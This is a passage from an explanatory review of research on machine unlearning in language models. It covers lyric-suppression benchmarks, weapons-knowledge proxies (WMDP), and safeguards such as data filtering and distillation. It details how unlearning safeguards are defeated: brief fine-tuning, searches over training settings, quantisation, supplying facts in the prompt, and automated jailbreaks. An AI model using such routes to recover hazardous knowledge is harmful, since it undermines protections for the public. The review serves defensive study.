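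The request is for narrow output suppression. The model should stop continuing the lyrics covered by the request word for word, but still answer questions about the song, reproduce other works as before and keep its general abilities.

### When a passage is extractable

CleanSlate gives the model 100 characters of a work and computes the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100. If the probability is at least 0.001, the passage counts as extractable. One pass of the passage through the model gives the probability of each token given the text before it. Multiplying these probabilities for the tokens in the continuation gives the probability of the whole continuation, without generating thousands of answers.

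Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, introduced this way of measuring and connected it to repeated attempts. If the model reproduces a passage with probability p, the chance of at least one reproduction in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. It is about 10 per cent with 100 samples and about 95 per cent with 3,000. When Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 passages, the results matched the formula.

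The threshold comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), who used it for 50-token continuations in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. To reach 0.001 over 50 tokens, a model must give each token a probability of about 87 per cent on average. They tested the threshold on books published after the models' training ended. In one novel, every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations was at least a trillion times less likely than the threshold requires. A 50-token passage that meets the threshold is therefore almost certainly memorised.

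CleanSlate's continuations are about half as long. A hundred characters of English come to roughly 25 tokens, which need an average probability of only about 76 per cent each. Jha and colleagues found that two models gave high probabilities to passages of "Drive", a 2025 song by The Weeknd, although both models predate it. The chorus is so repetitive that the first 100 characters make the next 100 easy to predict. Why the model can continue the song matters little to the publisher, but it matters to the developer because some extractable passages don't come from any training document.

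A model can still reproduce a passage whose probability has dropped below the threshold. CleanSlate counts a fall from 0.0011 to 0.0009 as a success, but the chance of a reproduction in 1,000 samples only drops from 67 to 59 per cent. The measure also requires an exact match. Cooper and colleagues note that for passages near the threshold, a model will often produce a nearly identical version on the first try.

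### The works and the requests

CleanSlate contains 4,616 songs from the annual Billboard Hot 100 charts for 1970 to 2025, and 50 books, mostly out-of-copyright texts from Project Gutenberg. Jha and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They slid the 200-character window along every work in steps of ten characters, which gave about four million test passages. They called a work extractable from a model if at least 5 per cent of its passages were extractable.

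This has to be done separately for each model and work because memorisation varies so much. Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a book Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce in pieces, counting only those it had at least a 1 per cent chance of generating. The figure was 91 per cent for the first Harry Potter book but less than 0.4 per cent for the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. A company asked to remove *Sandman Slim* might have almost nothing to suppress.

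Each CleanSlate request covers 50 works that the given model can reproduce, except for Olmo-3-7B, for which only 38 works qualified. Even in these works, most passages are not extractable. In Llama-3.1-8B's request, 599 of the 8,513 passages pass the threshold. Choruses tend to pass, but verses often do not.

The requests consist almost entirely of songs, at least for the smaller models. A novel as long as *The Great Gatsby* would alone produce about 27,000 passages, but the whole request has only 8,000 to about 10,000 for four of the six models. The results below therefore provide little evidence about books.

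Jha and colleagues used a language model to write 12,088 questions about the contents of the works, to check that the models still know the works after unlearning. One question asks where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, which is in the cupboard under the stairs. Before unlearning, the models answered between 22 and 35 per cent of the questions correctly when allowed five attempts. Six standard tests measure general ability, including mathematics, reasoning, reading comprehension and writing code.

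### How a song spreads through a corpus

Jha and colleagues searched three collections for exact matches to see what a developer would have to find. One was a January 2025 web crawl of about nine trillion tokens. The other two were samples of the training data for the Olmo 3 models, one from pretraining and one from midtraining, a later stage that uses a smaller, more selective mix. The researchers measured coverage, the share of a work's words that lie inside an exact match of at least n words.

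In the midtraining sample, matches of five words or more cover 94.2 per cent of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and matches of 25 words or more cover 56.4 per cent. The matches come from at least 147 documents. A company that deleted every lyrics page from its training data would not remove them all, because the song also appears in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report on a flash mob, filler text in a programming answer, a restaurant review that works the chorus into a description of a sandwich, and a page of pick-up lines.

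Half of the works in CleanSlate have matches in 119 or more documents of the same sample, so the number of documents is less remarkable than it seems. Many of those matches may be stock phrases that the songwriter and the web page both happened to use. The coverage for 25 words is better evidence of real copying, because two writers rarely produce the same 25 words by chance. However, the search misses a copy if a single capital letter or line break has changed, and it also misses translations.

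A song's lyrics can spread across the web within weeks. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on 31 December 2024, and by the January 2025 crawl, every word of the lyrics was part of a passage of at least 50 words that also appeared in the crawl. Some of the song's 50-word passages had more than 10,000 copies.

New songs also borrow text from old documents. About 20 per cent of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" has matches of seven words or more in the midtraining sample, which predates the song. The song quotes a poem from 1910, and its outro, as Shazam gives it, begins "Death is nothing at all". If the publisher asked a company to suppress "Red Terror", a search for matching text would return copies of the poem, and using them for unlearning could stop the model from quoting a poem that anyone is free to quote.

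Cooper and colleagues found the same problem with books. They tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could reproduce passages from four small parts of the book. Those parts contain famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama, and the model had not learned the passages from a copy of the book.

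Jha and colleagues also plotted the number of matches and the model's probability of continuing the text along each work, and the peaks tend to coincide. They acknowledge that this does not prove the model learned the text from the matching documents. A chorus, for example, appears on many web pages but also repeats within the song, and either could make it easy for the model to continue.

### Text that survives its own removal

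Even if a company deletes every exact copy of a passage and retrains from scratch, the new model may still complete the passage word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, using small models of up to 2.8 billion weights and 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They first looked for documents whose opening 25 tokens led a trained model to produce the next 25 exactly, and found about 150,000 for the model with 1.6 billion weights. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages and trained a new model on the remaining text. The new models could still complete up to 40 per cent of the deleted passages word for word.

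As deletion of the exact copies this is a complete success, but as output suppression it often fails.

For every surviving passage that Liu and colleagues traced, they found near-copies the filter had missed. One genealogy website, for instance, uses the same sentences on its pages about the McSweeneys and the Ragsdales, changing only the surname. Training on one family's page can therefore give the model most of what it needs to complete the other's.

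A stricter filter works better but removes much more of the training data. When Liu and colleagues deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the new model completed only about 1 per cent of the target passages, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. This filter removed 31 per cent of the training data, compared with 0.05 per cent for the filter that removed exact copies.

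The figure of 40 per cent probably overstates the problem for songs, because the passages that models memorise at the start of web documents include a lot of boilerplate, and songs are not written by filling in a template. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the design with a different model, found many memorised boilerplate passages, especially software licences. But songs do have near-copies, in misheard lyrics, cover versions and transcriptions with different punctuation.

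A developer who searches only for exact copies of a text will miss altered copies, and a model can learn the original from those too. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for the models to have seen, made up to 2,000 versions of each, and replaced about half the tokens in every version with random ones. After a little fine-tuning on versions of one such text, even a model with half a billion weights could reproduce the original exactly. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted altered copies in training data and measured how well a membership-inference attack could detect the original passage, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The attack scored 0.90 with ten exact copies, 0.68 with ten copies that had about a third of their tokens replaced, and 0.59 with one exact copy.

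### Searching for the forget set

Jha and colleagues tried three ways of building a forget set by search, using the text of the requested work as the query. Two use BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. One searches the pretraining sample and the other searches the midtraining sample. The third uses the Infini-gram-mini index to find the longest stretches of the work that appear word for word in the midtraining sample. All three split the text they find into passages in the test's format, with at most 128 passages per requested work.

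A fourth forget set consists of every test passage from the requested works, including those that were not extractable to begin with, so it requires no search. The table shows results averaged over the six models for SimNPO, which lowers the probability of the forget text until it reaches a margin.

| Forget set | Fall in extractable passages, requested works | Fall in extractable passages, other works | Change in general ability |
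|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining sample | 21.4% | 23.4% | −0.5 points |
| BM25, midtraining sample | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.0 points |
| Exact matches, midtraining sample | 21.6% | 26.2% | −0.4 points |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% | −5.5 points |

Across the three searches, unlearning removed about a fifth of what the publisher wanted removed and a slightly larger share of other works. The results depended much more on the model than on which search the developer used. With BM25 on the pretraining sample, requested passages fell by 43 per cent in Olmo-3-32B and other works by 31 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, other works fell more than requested passages, by 51 per cent compared with 29 per cent. Almost nothing changed in Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B.

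The search worked well for the larger Olmo model but hardly at all for the smaller one, even though the collections come from the Olmo models' own training data and the other developers used different mixes.

Training on the test passages removed nearly everything requested, but also most of what the models were supposed to keep. Llama-3.1-8B lost all 599 extractable passages in the requested works and all 11,130 in the other works. Its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 64.6 to 27.0. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions about the content of songs and books fell from 34.7 to 12.8, so it lost well over half of the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

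Jha and colleagues do not offer the fourth forget set as a practical method, because it assumes access to the test. It is more realistic than this suggests, since a publisher can supply the lyrics and a developer can cut them into short passages without seeing any test. But training and testing use the same passages, cut at the same points, which is unrealistic. A user might instead ask for the second verse by name, or paste in a longer opening. The 99.4 per cent measures how well the model unlearned the prompts it had trained on, and other prompts could easily give a lower figure.

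The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of which text was chosen from the effect of how much was used. SimNPO made one pass over each forget set, so a larger set meant more training. The test passages gave about three times as many examples as BM25 on the pretraining sample for Llama-3.1-8B, and about 25 times as many for Olmo-3-32B. Some of the advantage of the test passages, and some of the damage they did, may come from the extra training. Jha and colleagues treat the size of the forget set as part of what a selection method produces, which is reasonable for a developer who wants to compare whole procedures. But the comparison doesn't show how the searches would have done with as many examples.

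### One forget set, three methods

Jha and colleagues tested whether the searches had given weak results because the developer had found the wrong text. They applied two other methods, UNDIAL and RMU, to the same forget sets on the three models with seven or eight billion weights. UNDIAL trains the model towards its own predictions with the correct token's score lowered, and RMU scrambles the model's activations on forget text.

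| Forget set | Method | Fall, requested works | Fall, other works | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining sample | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 points |
| | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 points |
| | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 points |
| The test passages themselves | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 points |
| | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 points |
| | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 points |

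With the same searched text, suppression ranged from 10.5 to 98.2 per cent depending on the unlearning method. The text was evidently good enough for UNDIAL, so SimNPO's poor result does not show that the search failed. With the other two searches, UNDIAL reduced requested passages by 92.9 and 84.5 per cent, but it again reduced other works by nearly as much.

RMU's 32.8 per cent is an average of very different outcomes. Requested passages fell by 97.0 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, by 1.6 per cent in Qwen3-8B and not at all in Olmo-3-7B. Llama-3.1-8B was also unusable afterwards, solving about 2 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, down from about half.

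These results depend on the settings as well as the methods. UNDIAL and RMU made two passes over the forget set, while SimNPO made one, and SimNPO's forget loss had an eighth of the weight. The weights are hard to compare because the losses are on different scales. More training might have brought SimNPO closer to UNDIAL on the searched text. RMU is known to be sensitive to its settings, and all three models used the same RMU settings. The table covers only three methods, with one group of settings for each, so it cannot establish which method is best.

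UNDIAL had a small average effect on general ability but a larger effect on reading comprehension. When the models were given the test passages, Olmo-3-7B's reading-comprehension score rose by 11.4 points after unlearning, while the other two models' scores fell by 6.4 and 5.4. Unlearning songs is unlikely to have improved Olmo's comprehension, so the gain may come from a change in how it phrases its answers. UNDIAL largely preserved the models' other abilities, and no model's average score fell by more than 1.2 points.

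SimNPO's damage is less predictable. Jha and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the models with requests of 100 works instead of 50. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average loss of general ability under SimNPO shrank from 10.4 points to 1.5, although the larger request should have done more damage. UNDIAL's loss was 1.2 points, so its clear advantage at 50 works had almost disappeared. In Qwen3-8B, SimNPO now did slightly less damage than UNDIAL. It would take several runs of each experiment to tell how much of the original gap was chance. The loss of other works was more stable, staying at 99 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B under SimNPO and 93 per cent under UNDIAL.

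### Why the other works go too

In every one of these combinations where a method suppressed most of the requested text, it also suppressed most of the extractable text from other works. The best case was Olmo-3-7B with SimNPO and the test passages. The model lost all 582 requested passages and little general ability, but it also lost 72 per cent of its 2,108 extractable passages from other works.

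Jha and colleagues attribute this to shared language. Songs borrow from one another and from the same stock of phrases, so the documents that support one work also support others. Searching by words retrieves passages that belong to no particular song, and training directly on a song's text still affects passages that resemble it. This may well explain part of the damage, but 50 songs seem unlikely to share enough wording with thousands of others to explain the loss of every extractable passage in Llama-3.1-8B.

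Another possible explanation is the retained data, which in every experiment consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages and no other songs or books. SimNPO and UNDIAL therefore trained the model to stay fluent in encyclopaedic prose but not to remember other lyrics. On TOFU, unlearning damaged knowledge of close neighbours most even when the retained data included them, so leaving them out can only increase the damage. Adding other songs would be the obvious fix, but it would train the model to recite lyrics whose owners might also object. Books that are out of copyright don't have this problem.

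The models may also have learned something more general than which songs to forget. UNDIAL's training could, for instance, make a model worse at reciting any memorized text. If so, the choice of forget set would hardly matter, and the search would have contributed little to UNDIAL's 98.2 per cent with searched text. A developer could test this by running UNDIAL on songs that nobody had asked to suppress, then measuring how much the model still recites of the requested ones.

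The threshold may exaggerate the damage to other works as well. Jha and colleagues chose the requested works because the models could reproduce a good deal of them, so their passages may start with higher probabilities. A passage at 0.002 stops counting as extractable once its probability has halved, while one at 0.5 has to become 500 times less likely. If other works have more passages near the threshold, the same proportional drop in probability would make them appear more damaged than they were. This could explain why Llama-3.1-8B lost a larger share of other works than of the requested ones, but not a loss of 100 per cent.

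A forget set can also be made of generated text. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, generated textbook chapters about the Harry Potter novels worked better than excerpts from the novels. But the goal there was to remove the model's knowledge of the novels, which CleanSlate aims to preserve. A forget set full of plot facts would probably do harm by CleanSlate's standard.

How much the loss of other works matters depends on what the company wants. UNDIAL came close to stopping the model from reciting any lyrics, without much harm to general ability, so it might suit a company with that aim. Such a company also wouldn't need to work out which documents the model learned a particular song from. But if the effect extends beyond lyrics, the model would also lose the ability to quote Poe or the King James Bible accurately.

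## Experiments on dangerous knowledge

A music publisher can send the developer the lyrics it wants removed. Safety staff who want a model to lose knowledge useful for weapons have no such text, and failure could do far more harm than reproducing lyrics. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and a user who finds the right wording may still get it. Removing the knowledge would prevent this, however the request is worded. Li and colleagues made this case when they released WMDP in 2024. They had in mind models that a company serves through its own interface. The company would unlearn the hazardous material before serving the model, and again if a customer's fine-tuning restored it.

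The argument works only if unlearning removes the knowledge. If it merely makes the knowledge harder to reach, unlearning has the same weakness as refusal.

### What WMDP measures

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. A public test of real weapons knowledge would help attackers, so the questions cover material that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it.

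Li and colleagues removed questions that experts considered too sensitive, but kept 122 of the biology questions as a private test. Both models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This is fair evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones of the same type.

Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may know the facts without being able to combine them into a plan. They take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge, which is more doubtful. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, so a model could score far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing without knowing any biology. An unlearned model that scores 30 per cent does worse than it would by using this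 trick, which suggests that unlearning has disrupted how it handles the questions, as well as, or instead of, removing facts. This fits the earlier finding that one virus name among the options can ruin an RMU model's answer to an unrelated question.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore used two stricter versions of the biology test. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options, so the model can't compare them.

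### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Li and colleagues tested unlearning on two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. The scores below are for CUT, an early version of RMU. CUT used the model itself to calculate the direction in which to push the activations, whereas RMU chooses it at random. SSD and SCRUB are the methods described earlier.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
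| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, early RMU | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, early RMU | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

RMU's scores were already so close to chance that later methods could hardly improve on them. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score fell from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent, while MMLU fell from 58.9 to 58.1. That is slightly less forgetting than early RMU achieved in 2024, with slightly less damage. The method redirects activations while the model runs and does not change the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. *Disentangling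 Forgetting from Utility* (2026) claims lower hazard scores than RMU on two models, with slightly higher MMLU. Xu and colleagues' best biology score was already at chance.

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the methods, because the teams used different models and settings, and a difference of two points near 25 per cent is little evidence of how much a model knows. The more useful results since 2024 concern how easily the knowledge comes back.

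### Why there is no natural forget set

Li and colleagues built the forget set from the biology papers they had used to write the questions. The forget set therefore closely matched the test, although the method never trained on the questions themselves. A developer worried about some other danger would not have such a close match.

RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text as the retain set than with the ordinary biology and computer-security text collected for that purpose. Retained text that was too close to the forget set tended to teach the model the hazardous material again. But with Wikipedia text, nothing in training indicated which biology to keep. Scores held up on college biology and college computer science but fell sharply on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the hazards. The method had removed introductory material that any student might need.

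Some of this overlap is inherent in the subject. WMDP counts research on viral vectors as hazardous, but doctors use viral vectors in gene therapy. Li and colleagues judged that wide public access to this information had little value and could do harm. A hospital might judge differently, and training documents have no labels that would resolve the disagreement.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, see a deeper difficulty in that removing knowledge may not remove capability. They argue that a model that has lost a specific hazardous fact may still work out the same result from harmless facts it kept.

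Yoon and colleagues give a harmless example of how facts depend on one another. Suppose a developer wants to remove from a model the fact that Paris is the capital of France. If the model retains the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital and that it is in Paris, it can infer the removed fact. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove one of those two facts as well, and then any others that imply it. For weapons knowledge, the supporting facts may be ordinary chemistry or programming.

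Barez and colleagues argue that models can rebuild removed knowledge in this way, but they do not measure how often it happens. The problem will probably grow as models get better at reasoning, and Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B are poor guides to how well a much stronger model could reconstruct what was removed.

Removal can also weaken other safeguards. A model that no longer recognises a security flaw can't warn a programmer about it, and may write the same flaw into new code. Barez and colleagues therefore expect that keeping a model safe may require some of the knowledge the developer wants to remove. They also expect developers to revise the target repeatedly as they find new ways the harmful ability can appear, so even a good forget set would be provisional.

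### Knowledge that returns after further training

Li and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden knowledge by training a simple classifier to read the right answer from an unlearned model's activations. The classifier did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated attack on one question from each of two fields. The attack jailbroke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They concluded that unlearning had done more than mask the information.

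That conclusion has not held up. Scrambled activations can make knowledge unreadable while leaving the weights that encode it largely intact. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed an experiment to test whether unlearning removes knowledge from the weights or only makes it unreadable.

Deeb and Roger wanted to show that an unlearned model still had a fact without teaching it that fact. Suppose a model has unlearned the dates of many historical events. If researchers retrain it on four fifths of the dates and it then gives the remaining fifth correctly, those answers must already have been in the weights, because one event's date does not reveal another's. Deeb and Roger retrained the model on 628 unlearned facts and tested it on 157 other unlearned facts.

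They measured the outcome with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are for the 157 held-out facts. Giving the original model the same retraining matters because practice with multiple-choice questions could raise any model's score.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from dates of events, academic subjects and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Where unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5 per cent, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method.

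Most of the knowledge was still there, but the 88 per cent slightly overstates how much came back, because it is a ratio of scores and a model that guesses also scores 25 per cent. If the original model scored 70 per cent after retraining, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 62. Subtracting 25 from both scores leaves 37 points out of 45, or about four fifths.

Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model was useless, with accuracy on retained questions down to 25 per cent. Retraining still brought back most of the dates, so the need to protect other knowledge does not explain why RMU failed to remove them.

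The results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35 per cent for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31 per cent after the same retraining, so these two methods left little knowledge that the test could detect. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove. They had only one dataset of this type. If they are right, though, TOFU and MUSE, which both add the forget set by fine-tuning, overstate how well the same methods would remove what a model learned in its main training.

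The test can show that unlearning failed, but it cannot prove success, because a method might hide each fact in a different way, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case by training a model to hide certain people's birthdays but not other people's. Unlearning cut its accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 35 per cent, and retraining brought it back to 83 per cent. The test also needs facts that do not imply one another, so it cannot test for a skill such as programming.

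An attacker in this experiment already has most of the hazardous facts, but in practice an attacker may need much less. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), training an RMU model on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a related method that also redirects a model's activations on hazardous text, soon lost its effect when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles. A customer who adapts a model to an ordinary purpose could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

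O'Brien and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Jain and others (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability almost unchanged. A little more training on almost anything can then disturb the wrapper.

### Defences against retraining

Several newer methods are designed to make unlearning harder to reverse. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) adds a defence called BECON to NPO and tests NPO with and without it on Zephyr-7B. After NPO alone, the model answered 26 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly. After further training on 60 examples from the forget set, it answered 63 per cent correctly, about the same as the original model. With BECON, it answered 36 per cent correctly after the same training.

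*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test and corrects for a flaw in many such comparisons. A method that forgets less has less to recover, so its score rises less after retraining, which can make it look more robust than it is. The paper therefore compares versions that start from nearly the same forgetting score. With the paper's own addition, models still recover less on both datasets.

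These are real improvements against the attacks the researchers chose, but an attacker can use others. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods, including some said to resist retraining, and varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With enough variation, none of the methods stopped the model from relearning the biology. Deeb and Roger found the same with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. After a wider search over training settings, the protected model did as well as a retrained original model. BECON's result may hold up under a similar search, but a test with 60 examples can't establish that.

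In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, the retraining used the hazardous material itself, so some of the "recovered" knowledge may have been newly learned. This makes it harder to tell what unlearning removed, but it matters less when testing a safeguard. Such a test measures how much work an attacker needs to do, and the natural comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) still lists robustness against relearning among the field's open problems.

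### Compression and facts supplied in the prompt

Companies often compress a model by quantisation before running it. Yoon and colleagues list this among the ordinary changes that have exposed supposedly forgotten information. They cite it as a problem for unlearning in general. There is much less evidence on whether compression exposes weapons knowledge than on whether further training does.

Compression can undo unlearning by rounding away small changes to the weights. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.51 to 0.54 and compression rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.5, and the compressed weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning. Methods that protect a model's general ability by making small changes would be the most vulnerable. A company can manage this risk for a model it serves by testing the compressed version before serving it. The risk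 is harder to manage for a published model, because other people will compress it in their own ways.

A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of papers in WMDP's forget set and asked models each question with and without the abstract. Models that had never trained on the hazardous material did well when given the abstract, so they could still use facts they had not learned. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, because it disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text even when the text is in the prompt.

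How much this matters depends on whether the user, or the model with a search tool, can find the right paper. If so, O'Brien and colleagues expect the model to add little, because the user could have read the paper without the model's help. That seems right for looking up a fact, but it is less convincing if the hard part is understanding twenty papers and fitting them together, which a test with one abstract per question does not measure.

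### Filtering the data before training

If unlearning leaves the knowledge in the weights, a developer could instead keep the model from learning it. Li and colleagues had dismissed this option partly because users could add the knowledge later by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues measured how hard that would be.

They filtered the training data in two stages. A keyword search passed any document with fewer than two suspicious terms, which cleared about 92 per cent of documents with little computation. A small language model, trained on documents that experts had labelled, could then review the rest. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with different amounts of filtering. The strictest version skipped the review and removed every document flagged by the keyword search, which was 8.4 per cent of the main training documents and 9.4 per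 cent of those used in midtraining. Adding the review reduced the share removed from midtraining to 5.0 per cent, because the reviewing model classified nearly half of the flagged documents there as harmless.

The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training a model, and took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. It therefore adds little work for a developer who is about to train a model anyway, but a developer with a finished model would also have to train it again, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

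Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking gave similar protection. Circuit breaking produced slightly lower scores when the models saw all four options. Filtering produced slightly lower scores when the options were hidden, with the filtered models at chance. This is roughly what one would expect if the filtered models were ignorant but could still use test-taking tricks, while circuit breaking had disrupted the answers of the models it was applied to.

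The difference appeared after further training, when the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about the hazardous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that this is more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' hazard scores.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think the main obstacle for an attacker may be finding good training material, and point to the $200,000 that WMDP cost. But Li and colleagues give that figure for the questions, while the attack used only the collected papers, so it may overstate the expense. On the other hand, text that taught someone to build a weapon would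 be harder to obtain than WMDP's deliberately mild substitute.

They also report no loss of unrelated abilities. To check that the models kept harmless biology knowledge, they used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions and left out virology and medical genomics because those overlap too much with WMDP. This exclusion is reasonable for a test of unrelated knowledge, but virology is also where RMU did the most damage, so the result doesn't show how much useful virology the filter removed along with the hazards.

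Filtering, like unlearning, requires developers to decide what counts as dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues took their definition from WMDP and drew their filter's keywords from its forget set. But a filter can be less precise than a forget set, because a developer who removes too many documents can replace them with others, and no single document has to represent the whole subject.

Two related experiments suggest limits to the approach. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology text to the midtraining data, expecting it to make the hazardous facts even harder to learn. The false text often raised the models' WMDP scores instead, perhaps because text that resembled biology helped them exploit the test's weaknesses. Other researchers had filtered out toxic language and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works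 for precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can develop from almost anything.

### Training a new model on an unlearned model's outputs

Developers with a finished model can also use distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began with what should have been an ideal case of unlearning. They trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never been exposed to it. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the unwanted ability back.

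This result matters for how deletion is defined as well as for safety. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a model directly to match the reference model's behaviour, which is the match that TOFU's forget quality metric tests, but the model retained the knowledge. A model can therefore closely match its reference on every question in a test and still differ from it after a little more training.

They then trained a randomly initialised student to imitate an unlearned model. The student picked up the behaviour they wanted without the hidden ability. A plausible reason is that the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it can't pick up knowledge that unlearning has kept out of them, even if the teacher's weights still contain it. Unlearning that only hides knowledge is a poor safeguard by itself, but it may be enough to prepare a teacher for this kind of training.

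The student can also pick up the teacher's faults. If unlearning has damaged the teacher's knowledge of virology, the student will learn the damaged version, and if the teacher leaks hazardous facts in the outputs used for training, the student may learn those. Starting from random weights also takes a lot of compute, because the student has to learn everything else from scratch. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore propose UNDO, which adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model and trains that copy to imitate the version without noise. The copy retains some of the model's knowledge, so it needs less training. Adding more noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge, but the copy then needs more training to recover the rest.

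They report that UNDO also makes unlearning more robust on WMDP. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this evidence comes from smaller models and weaker attacks than the evidence for filtering. The last row below gives the scale as they describe it.

| Approach | When the developer must act | Main cost | Test of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning alone | After training | A short round of fine-tuning | Ten unrelated examples restored most of an RMU model's hazardous ability |
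| Filtering | Before training | Under 1 per cent extra computation, or a full retraining if the model already exists | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, with 6.9 billion weights |
| Unlearning, then distillation | After training | A new training run for the student, shorter if it starts from a noised copy | Resistance in tests of up to 500 steps, with at most 0.5 billion weights |

Distillation could be most useful to companies that already train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, because they would only need to add an unlearning step before that training. It is still unknown whether the student model would continue to lack the unlearned knowledge after 10,000 steps, or at the size of a leading commercial model.

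### Models behind an interface

If a company serves a model through its own interface, users send and receive text. They cannot retrain the weights unless the company sells fine-tuning, so the most damaging results above do not apply directly. The company can also screen questions and answers, watch for suspicious accounts and replace the model if it finds a weakness.

Unlearning can be a useful extra safeguard. Suppose a company's screening misses one dangerous request in a hundred, and the unlearned model gives a useful answer to one dangerous request in ten. If the failures were independent, one request in a thousand would succeed. They probably aren't, because a disguised question that gets past the screening may also get past the unlearning, as the experiments with rewritten TOFU questions suggest. Unlearning still helps, but by less than this calculation implies.

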